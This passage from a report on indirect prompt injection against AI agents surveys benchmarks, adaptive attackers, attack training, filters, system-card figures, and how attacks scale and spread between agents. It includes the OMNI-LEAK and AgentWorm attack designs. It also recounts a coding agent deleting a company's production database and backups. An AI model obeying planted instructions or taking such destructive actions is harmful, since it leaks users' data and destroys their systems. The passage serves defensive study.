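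Testers often make sure that the agent reads the planted instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test whose scenarios Anthropic chose so that the agent would always see the attack. Such a test measures how often an agent obeys an attack it has read, not how often it meets one at work. Among random web pages, about 8 in a million contained one.

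### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Two public collections from 2024, InjecAgent by Zhan and colleagues and AgentDojo by Debenedetti and colleagues, became standard tests. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks set in simulated versions of a bank, a travel service, an office and the messaging program Slack. Researchers can run the same attacks on every model, which makes results easy to compare. But fixed attacks don't adapt to a defence as a real attacker would.

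In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, reported tests of a Claude model on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack had redirected the model 11% of the time. The strongest of the new attacks that testers developed against the model redirected it 81% of the time.

An adaptive attacker is a tester, now usually another model, that changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained this way. On the InjecAgent benchmark, every fixed attack failed against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, while PISmith reached a 95% success rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the paper scores the fixed attacks on one attempt but reports PISmith's results for both one and ten. Still, a developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have recorded a success rate of zero.

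Results like this one are common. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *PIArena* that many defences looked effective when their developers first reported them but proved weak against more varied attacks. They partly blame the lack of a common test platform. Adaptive tests are also limited. They use new attacks but, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes, still tend to borrow their scenarios from older collections, such as an imitation bank that has been widely used since 2024.

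### Training an agent on attacks

Most published redirection rates are for models that their developers have already trained to resist attacks. The developer runs an attacking model against the agent in a closed test environment, keeps every attack that works, and trains the agent on those attacks.

One method is imitation. The developer records what the agent does on a clean task, inserts an attack into the same email or page, and trains the agent to take the same steps as before. The other method is trial and reward, in which the agent attempts the task itself and gets a score at the end. In the notation used earlier, where Φ(τ) is 1 if the run τ fulfils the attacker's task, let Φᵤ(τ) be 1 if the run fulfils the user's task. The reward is

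r = Φᵤ(τ) × (1 − Φ(τ)),

which is 1 only if the agent finishes the user's job and doesn't do the attacker's.

Training can work very well against fixed attacks. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, succeeded 16.97% of the time before training. The rate fell to 1.05% when the model was trained and also given a standing instruction to look out for injections. The same instruction only lowered the untrained model's rate to 14.75%, so nearly all the improvement came from the training.

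However, the reward gives the same score, 0, to an agent that ignores the attack but stops halfway through the user's task and to one that obeys the attacker. He, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, finished 40.21% of AgentDojo's clean tasks before training, between 25.77% and 29.90% after training by reward, and about 16% after training by imitation. The imitation-trained versions were also the hardest Llama agents to redirect, but this is less impressive because they completed so few tasks.

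### The November 2026 result

He, Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that training an agent against a model that finds more working attacks makes the agent better defended. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer in 33.39%.

They then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that the models hadn't seen. One attack was fixed, and the other two were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack worked on.

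| Model and training method | Attacks in the smaller and larger sets | Redirected after the smaller set | Redirected after the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 4,282 and 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 and 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 1,671 and 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 and 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

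In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger set was easier to redirect. The headline that training on more attacks leaves agents easier to hijack is based on this result, which compares two training sets rather than trained and untrained agents. Zorz points out that the team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the trained version of that model that did worst, redirected in 19 tasks, was therefore harder to redirect than the unprotected one.

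The evidence is also weaker than "three out of four" suggests. For Llama, the larger set was only about 7% larger, so those two rows can't show much about size, and the results differed by only one task in one row and two in the other. The Qwen3-4B sets do differ in size, but their two results conflict. Most of the support comes from a difference of 19 tasks against 11, which chance could partly explain in a sample of 40.

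The experiment shows that thousands of extra attacks need not help, and He, Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An attacking model is rewarded for successful attacks, so once it finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by repeating the trick in new words. Both attackers had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording rather than technique. To test the explanation, the team sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well the techniques in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both attackers, that measure stopped improving early in the run. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the measure relies on a language model's ratings and a single outside set of attacks.

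The PIPETTE system rewards the attacking model for techniques it hasn't used before. Agents trained on the resulting attacks resisted nearly all fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks without attacks, compared with 61.86% for the original. These are all small models, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for large commercial ones. But OpenAI's automated retraining of its browser agent also depends on varied attacks, so the number of attacks found would be a poor measure of whether the retraining is working.

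### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input filter checks text before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic runs such filters, which it calls probes, in many of its products. Some products also have "auto mode", which adds a second program that checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks.

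Any filter will sometimes flag harmless text. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000, then in a million random web pages it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most 8 with real planted instructions. Zorz mentions PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards the emails it flags, so if it wrongly flags a supplier's email, the agent can't reply. Developers therefore have a reason to set filters leniently, which lets more attacks through. Anthropic's tables on prompt injection give attack success rates with and without probes, but no false alarm rate.

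Filters vary widely in how well they stop these attacks. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per scenario. With Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### Figures from Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a maker's description of a new model and its tests. Anthropic's cards give unusually detailed figures on planted instructions. VentureBeat compared several makers' disclosures around the release of Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic published some measures its rivals did not.

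VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 was operating a graphical desktop, looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt redirected it 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop test has 14 scenarios, so they are probably shares of only 14 scenarios.

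The July 2026 card for Opus 5 covers three settings. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models had extended reasoning switched on. The safeguards are auto mode in the browser and probes alone in the other two.

| Setting | Model | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
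| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Desktop, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
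| | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |

Opus 5 was much harder to redirect than Opus 4.8 in every setting tested. Otherwise, the ranking of the models depends on the setting. Mythos 5, a more powerful model, did about as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser, but only 0.45% of attempts worked against it in coding. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was harder to redirect than Opus 5 in the browser. A company can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to redirect, or that a good result for one kind of work carries over to another.

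The safeguards also worked far better in the browser than on the desktop. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the browser rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. On the desktop, probes cut the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and slightly more scenarios were broken with them than without. The check on outgoing actions may explain much of the difference, but the attacks and scenarios also differed, so the table isn't enough to confirm this.

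VentureBeat reported that no attack worked on Opus 4.6 in coding, but the system card for the later Opus 4.8 lists a 7.03% attack success rate in the same kind of test. The increase is more likely due to a better attacker than a weaker model, because the security firm Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, the automated tool used for the coding attacks.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to redirect leading models. It worked with the UK and US government AI testing bodies and several model makers to turn the results into a benchmark for comparing models. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked across several models, and all are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data or making payments.

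The benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5, that chance was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, it was 3.1% and 20.0%, and for Meta's Muse Spark, it was 16.5% after 15 attempts.

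By September 2026, when Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 at 15 attempts was 4.8% on the larger benchmark, up from 2.0% on the earlier version. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other makers' models, at 9.2%, and most of those models fell between 24% and 53%. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came from desktop work, where the rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%. No attack succeeded in scenarios where the agent worked through tools, as the accounts agent does.

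These comparisons between makers probably get the broad order right, but they aren't exact. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their probes and, as far as Anthropic knows, tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection. If anything, that should put Claude at a disadvantage. The selection of attacks can favour Claude, however, because a model that people attacked in the competition tends to do worse on the benchmark, which includes some attacks made for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had this problem in July, and Anthropic left such models out in September.

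Shade has a bias the other way. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses Shade, in 85 coding and personal-assistant scenarios, and warns readers to be careful with comparisons because Shade was trained against Claude models. It may be less effective against a competitor's model, in which case a low score for that model would partly reflect Shade's lack of training against it.

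OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish research on prompt injection, and some of it includes figures, such as Guo and colleagues' success rates for GPT-5-Mini. But those figures come from different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. Anyone who wants to compare the companies on the same test has to use the results that Anthropic published for its rivals in its own card.

### One attempt and many

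Attackers can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5 on the July benchmark, p is 0.002 and k is 15, so the formula gives 3.0%. Gray Swan observed 2.0%. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, p is 0.178 and k is 200, so the formula gives almost exactly 100%, but the observed rate was 78.6%. The formula also overestimated the rate in other tests. The row for Opus 4.5 comes from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

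| Model and test, without the added safeguards | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
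| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The main reason is that the formula uses one average p for scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the scenarios can't be broken at all and each attempt in the other half succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 5%, which in the formula gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the attacker will succeed only in the weak half, in nearly every scenario, so the true figure is about 50%. The formula gives too high a figure whenever difficulty varies.

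The desktop row for Opus 5 is close to that imaginary case. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so about one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, while none worked in the other 13 scenarios. The average would understate the risk to a company whose own use of the agent resembled the scenario where the attacks worked.

Attempts also aren't independent. If a model recognises an attack, it will probably recognise the same attack with a few words changed, so the second attempt adds less than the first. An adaptive attacker, however, learns from each failure and may do better on the 50th attempt than on the first. Even so, the observed figures in these tests stayed below those the formula gives.

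This is partly good news for defenders, because a small chance of success per attempt doesn't necessarily grow into near certainty over many attempts. It also means that testers can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate, and have to measure it by running the attempts.

### A stronger attacker

Between July and September 2026, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. The rates below are for models with extended reasoning.

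| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Two months earlier, in July, Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding. Most, but not all, of the increase since then came from the change in attacker. When Anthropic repeated the test in September with the old version of Shade, Opus 5's rate was 2.68%, nearly five times the July figure.

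Anthropic uses classifiers to detect misuse of its models in hacking and biology. When one blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The September tests were the first to include this fallback, because customers would experience it too. In Opus 5's test with the old attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the answered requests. Opus 4.8 is much easier to redirect, so the safeguard against misuse made redirection more likely. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

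The fallback affected Fable 5.1 even more. In the test with the new attacker, every successful attack on it came in a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have contained milder attacks, because the classifier diverted the ones that looked most like hacking.

The September card also corrects a mistake that Gray Swan found in earlier cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning. The error doesn't change the rates quoted here, which are for models with reasoning on. But it shows how much readers have to take on trust, because no outsider could have found it from the published tables.

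Anthropic considers the new test a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. The test's attacker trained on the same scenarios it was scored on and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and the company may notice repeated failures. This argument is fair, but anyone can subscribe to the same product and practise on a private copy for as long as they like, much as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did. The company might not see any of the failures during that practice.

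### Whether browser attacks are nearly solved

The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, and there is a good case for this. In Anthropic's test of 129 scenarios, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 and against Opus 5 in 11, and auto mode blocked those 11. Ordinary planted text on the web is much cruder than the attacks in that test, and the 13 models in the earlier trial mostly did not follow it.

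But the browser attacks were probably not adapted to Opus 5, let alone to auto mode. According to the September card, its browser test uses attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 and then applied to later models, and the July test likely worked the same way. The zero shows that attacks which used to work no longer do. Opus 4.6 also had a zero in coding, which is a reason not to read more into this one.

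The zero also applies only with auto mode on. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, always runs with probes, so no customer gets the unprotected version behind the 3.70% figure. Customers who leave auto mode off get probes alone, and the July card has no browser figure for that setup. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so fewer people should have the weaker protection there.

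Anthropic designed the browser test, ran it and sells the product. It has published many results that make its own models look bad, including the 90.93% figure, so there is little reason to suspect it of hiding failures. The more common risk is that a company tests only for the attacks it has thought of. A test made of planted instructions would not have found the forged click that started tasks in Claude for Chrome. In August, Four Signals' *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) listed outside research on breaking auto mode, but the listing gives no success rate.

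Anthropic has newer models, including Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. They may well do better on every test here, but attackers will have newer tools too. The most useful number would be the success rate of an attacker who has spent weeks on the current model with auto mode switched on, and none of these tables contains it. For coding, that rate is probably below the 18.21% that got past Opus 5's probes, because auto mode would also have checked the tool calls. For the browser, the published rate of zero is a reasonable guide to old attacks but is very little help in predicting how often that attacker would succeed.

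## How speed, scale and shared models increase the damage

Planted instructions that succeed well under 1% of the time can still redirect an organisation's agents regularly if those agents read enough outside text. The damage also depends on how quickly the agents act, how many run the same model, and whether a redirected agent can pass a planted instruction on.

### How volume adds up

Consider an invented organisation with 500 agents, each of which reads 200 items a day. An item is one email, page, file or record. The accounts agent read three of them to answer a single question, so 200 items is fewer than 70 such tasks. Suppose that one item in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and that agents follow 0.5% of the planted instructions they read. The expected number of redirections in a year is

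500 × 200 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 × 365 ≈ 18.

That is about one every 20 days. A single agent working at the same rate would follow a planted instruction about once in 27 years, so it would probably never happen in a small pilot project.

Each input multiplies the total. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Redirections a year | Who controls this input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | |
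| 100 agents instead of 500 | 4 | The organisation |
| 50 items per agent per day instead of 200 | 5 | The organisation, through the tasks and sources it allows |
| 8 hostile items per million, as on the open web | 1.5 | Mostly outsiders, though the organisation can filter or exclude sources |
| 1 hostile item in 1,000 | 183 | The same |
| Success rate of 8.5% instead of 0.5% | 310 | The attacker and the model's maker, though the organisation chooses the model and its safeguards |

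The two success rates match the lowest and highest in a public competition, which were those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often.

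The share of hostile items is the least certain input, because nobody has published a count for business email. The two alternatives in the table give totals of 1.5 and 183, so any single total from this formula depends largely on a guess about that share. The organisation has more control over the number of agents and how much they read. Cutting either can mean getting less work done, unless the cut only removes reading that the agents' tasks don't need.

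The formula also counts each item once, although its text usually stays in the context and influences every later step. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AGENTSYS*, using an undefended agent on AgentDojo. In tasks with four steps, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the agent met the planted instruction at the first step, 15.38% at the second and never at the fourth. Differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap, but longer tasks probably give each planted instruction more chances to work.

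### Seconds to act, days to notice

A redirected agent can often finish before anyone looks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and can include many tool calls. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch an agent.

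By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But users can't recall an email by interrupting the agent after it has sent it.

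Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements, usually without seeing the rest of the customer's system. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker chooses the action and can choose an irreversible one, such as sending private data to an outsider.

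In April 2026, a coding agent accidentally deleted a company's production database and backups in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted both, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody had planted an instruction, but a planted instruction could lead to the same request, and a person watching the screen could not have stopped it. A check before the request ran might have stopped it, and backups outside the agent's permissions would have survived.

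Organisations usually take far longer than that to notice an intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time before discovery at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A few very long cases can raise an average, and the two reports cover different sets of incidents. Both are about intrusions in general, so a redirected agent might take more or less time to discover.

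With delays like these, it hardly matters whether the agent took 45 seconds or an hour. Human attackers are also fast. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Some groups break in and then hand access over to a second group. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself.

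Agents speed up the part of an attack where the attacker used to wait for an employee to act. For example, an agent that checks mail on a schedule can act on a planted instruction at three in the morning.

The attack on Cline's users began with the unauthorised release at 3:26 am Pacific time. A slower agent would have made little difference, because the developers had taken weeks to deal with the weakness and then missed the exposed token. According to Cline's post-mortem, the page they used to check showed no active tokens.

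### When one text works on many agents

The 500 agents in the invented example probably run the same model with similar settings, so a planted instruction that works on one of them may work on the others.

The yearly average of 18 redirected agents doesn't show this risk. Suppose the year's 3,650 hostile items arrive in about seven campaigns, each sending the same text to all 500 agents, and that each text has a 0.5% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. The average is still 18 a year, but nothing happens in most years, and about once every 27 years an attacker redirects all 500 agents together. An organisation that can cope with one redirected agent every 20 days may not be able to cope with 500 at once.

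Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 attacks from the competition, including on the models they had first worked on. Many failed the second time, but Claude and GPT models again followed at least half of the attacks that had worked on them before. At a rate of half, a text that had worked once would redirect about 250 of the 500 agents, assuming they were all doing similar work.

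Running different models gives some protection, but how much depends on which model the attacker practised on. Across the 15 models in the rerun, attack success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. None of the attacks that had beaten the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

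*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in different tests. In tasks where attacks redirected OpenAI's GPT-5, they also redirected another model 82.5% of the time on average. In tasks where they redirected the weaker DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39.1%. So a company that adds a second model can't count on it to resist an attack that has redirected its strongest one.

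Such attacks are hard to find, however, and the 44 came from about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer by themselves. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), found that most attacks were tailored to one model and one harmful action, but a significant minority worked more widely with small changes.

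An attacker may need only a few widely usable attacks. In the 2026 competition, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Organisations that share a model also share its improvements. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the same collection of attacks on two generations of Google's model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were included because they had beaten the older one. There were at most 369 of these, and even if all of them had worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would have worked on the older model.

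A customer who switched every agent to the new model would therefore have gained a lot of protection in one step. Central fixes can be even easier for customers, as when Microsoft closed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers. The benefit depends on customers getting the update, and on the update being an improvement, since a mistake in a shared safeguard also reaches everyone who uses it.

### How an instruction spreads between agents

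A redirected agent can write an email, record or file that another agent reads. The planted instruction may then reach agents that the attacker couldn't contact directly.

Each agent redirected by a planted instruction leads to n × q more on average, where n is the number of other agents it reaches and q is the share of those that both follow the instruction and pass it on. If n × q is above 1, the spread can grow until there are no new agents to reach, but below 1 it dies out. With q at 0.5%, each redirected agent would have to reach more than 200 others for the spread to grow.

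In some experiments the success rate per step, q, is much higher. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested instructions that agents copied into their own settings and then passed on, following each chain for up to five steps. On one route the meaning of the text changed as agents passed it on, which reduced the success rate to 74% per step and the average chain to 3.0 steps. Even at 74%, the attack would spread if each compromised agent reached two others. One of the most common barriers was getting the text into the settings file, which failed in an average of 23% of trials across five models. Once the text was there, no agent removed it, even after five restarts. These were purpose-built attacks on test systems, with only ten chains for each combination of conditions.

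### OMNI-LEAK

An attack can also spread within one organisation's team of agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) studies a common design in which an orchestrator agent divides a task among specialised agents. In the test system, one specialist looked up staff records in a database and another sent email. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only if the person asking had permission to see it, so an attacker with an ordinary account could not get the private data just by asking.

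The attacker instead put a planted instruction in the public table. When a colleague with full access later asked an ordinary question, such as which department someone worked in, the database agent could read the instruction and fetch the private numbers using the colleague's permissions. It then got the orchestrator to have them emailed out. The access controls worked as designed. The attacker needed to reach only one of the three agents directly.

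Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models. They used ten planted instructions in two versions, one of which assumed the attacker knew how the database was organised. A run counted only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of database and both versions.

| Model running all three agents | Runs that leaked the data |
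|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 in 4 to 1 in 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 in all 3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None |

Knowing how the database was organised roughly doubled or tripled an attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 but made less difference against the other vulnerable models. Hiding those details would therefore be weak protection. Sonnet 4 had a clean record when the system included the email agent, but in a version without that agent, where the attack aimed to get the private numbers copied into the public table, Sonnet 4 sometimes copied them.

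With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, the data leaked in between 1 in 6 and 1 in 16 runs. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the attacker's instruction as it passed it on, and Sonnet 4 no longer detected the attack. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. A company that uses a cheap model to read outside text and a stronger one to make decisions may therefore be better protected if it swaps them.

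Naik and colleagues warn that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people. That holds if each person asks one question a day and every question leads the agent to the planted text. But in their main results, the only rate of 1 in 500 comes from o4-mini, which leaked once in one set of 500 runs and never in its other 2,500. The results for GPT-4.1 mini are much stronger evidence of danger. Newer models may resist these attacks better than the five tested, which all date from 2025, but the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapts might succeed more often.

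### The promptware paper

In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), including Schneier, argued in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that planted instructions now resemble malicious software more than single tricks. They call them "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. getting the text into the model's context
2. getting round the model's restrictions
3. finding out what the agent can reach
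4. remaining available for later sessions
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
6. lateral movement
7. doing the intended harm

They compiled 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

The 21 recent cases are all demonstrations or flaws disclosed by researchers and security firms, and none is known to have harmed a victim. Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" but don't explain how they chose them. The table therefore shows what skilled people have managed to do, but not how common such attacks are. The increase in lateral movement may partly reflect what researchers found interesting and the greater attention that dramatic demonstrations attract.

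Four stages is also an easier threshold to meet than it sounds. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox, as emails normally do, until Copilot retrieved it. Lateral movement is a broad category too. In three of the eight cases, the agent used its existing permissions to reach other software or expose a service. Only two involved instructions that copied themselves onward, one through email or files and the other through code repositories.

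The paper is more persuasive about the direction of the risk. A planted instruction that can only spoil one answer has one victim, but one that can spread to other systems (lateral movement) can affect many. A shorter article with the same title, by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 demonstration in which an email assistant copied a planted instruction into messages it drafted. When the user sent those messages, the instruction reached the recipients' assistants. The article calls the spread "sublinear", so it was slower than "worm" might suggest.

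### What holds scale back

Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the accounts agent can write to only ten new addresses a day, a redirected agent can't send an instruction to every supplier while the clerk is at lunch. In the formula for spread, the limit lowers n. But it doesn't stop an agent from doing serious damage with a single action, as the agent at PocketOS did with one request.

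Differences in permissions also make a mass attack less profitable. If one text reaches 500 agents but only 20 can make payments, an instruction to pay an invoice can work on at most 20. An attacker who doesn't know what an agent can do has to guess or use a vaguer instruction, whereas the competition's participants knew the exact action they needed. This protection is weaker when an organisation gives all its agents the same broad access to save time. Restricting what agents pass to each other can also help. In Wen and colleagues' system, separate agents read the outside text and return only values in a fixed format, and that separation alone cut attack success to 2.19% in their tests.

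So far, most people who plant instructions have shown little skill, and criminals still mainly target employees. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had put malicious prompts into AI tools, so the activity isn't confined to demonstrations. That count may include both direct and indirect attacks. Attackers' low average skill offers little protection because they can copy text. One participant's template worked on nine models, and Proofpoint found sellers already offering ready-made planted instructions to people who couldn't write their own.

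## How this differs from an employee falling for phishing

Most organisations already train staff to resist phishing, so it is natural to treat an agent as another employee who might fall for it. Malik (2026) does this in *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk*, describing prompt injection as phishing that targets an AI system. Malik was writing on behalf of KnowBe4, which sells security training and tools for monitoring agents.

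In both attacks, the attacker sends a message that the reader trusts too much, and the reader then uses authority that the attacker lacks. An attacker who wants a rival supplier's prices can't open the manufacturer's finance system, but the clerk and the clerk's agent can. By Hardy's definition, a clerk who falls for phishing is a confused deputy too.

The *2026 DBIR*, the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report from the US telecoms company Verizon, separates phishing from pretexting. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits, while in pretexting the attacker talks to the victim, often by phone, and can answer objections. Most planted instructions work like phishing in this respect, because the attacker has to anticipate everything in one text.

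### How often employees click

Verizon collected results from 8,395 simulated phishing campaigns, in which organisations send their own staff harmless fake phishing messages. In the median campaign, 1.4% of people clicked. The median for simulations by phone call or text message was closer to 2%, but that figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

Malik cites another Verizon figure, that people were involved in 62% of breaches. This covers many kinds of unintentional involvement, including mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person. Attacks that deceive people, which Verizon classes as social engineering, accounted for only 16% of breaches. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%.

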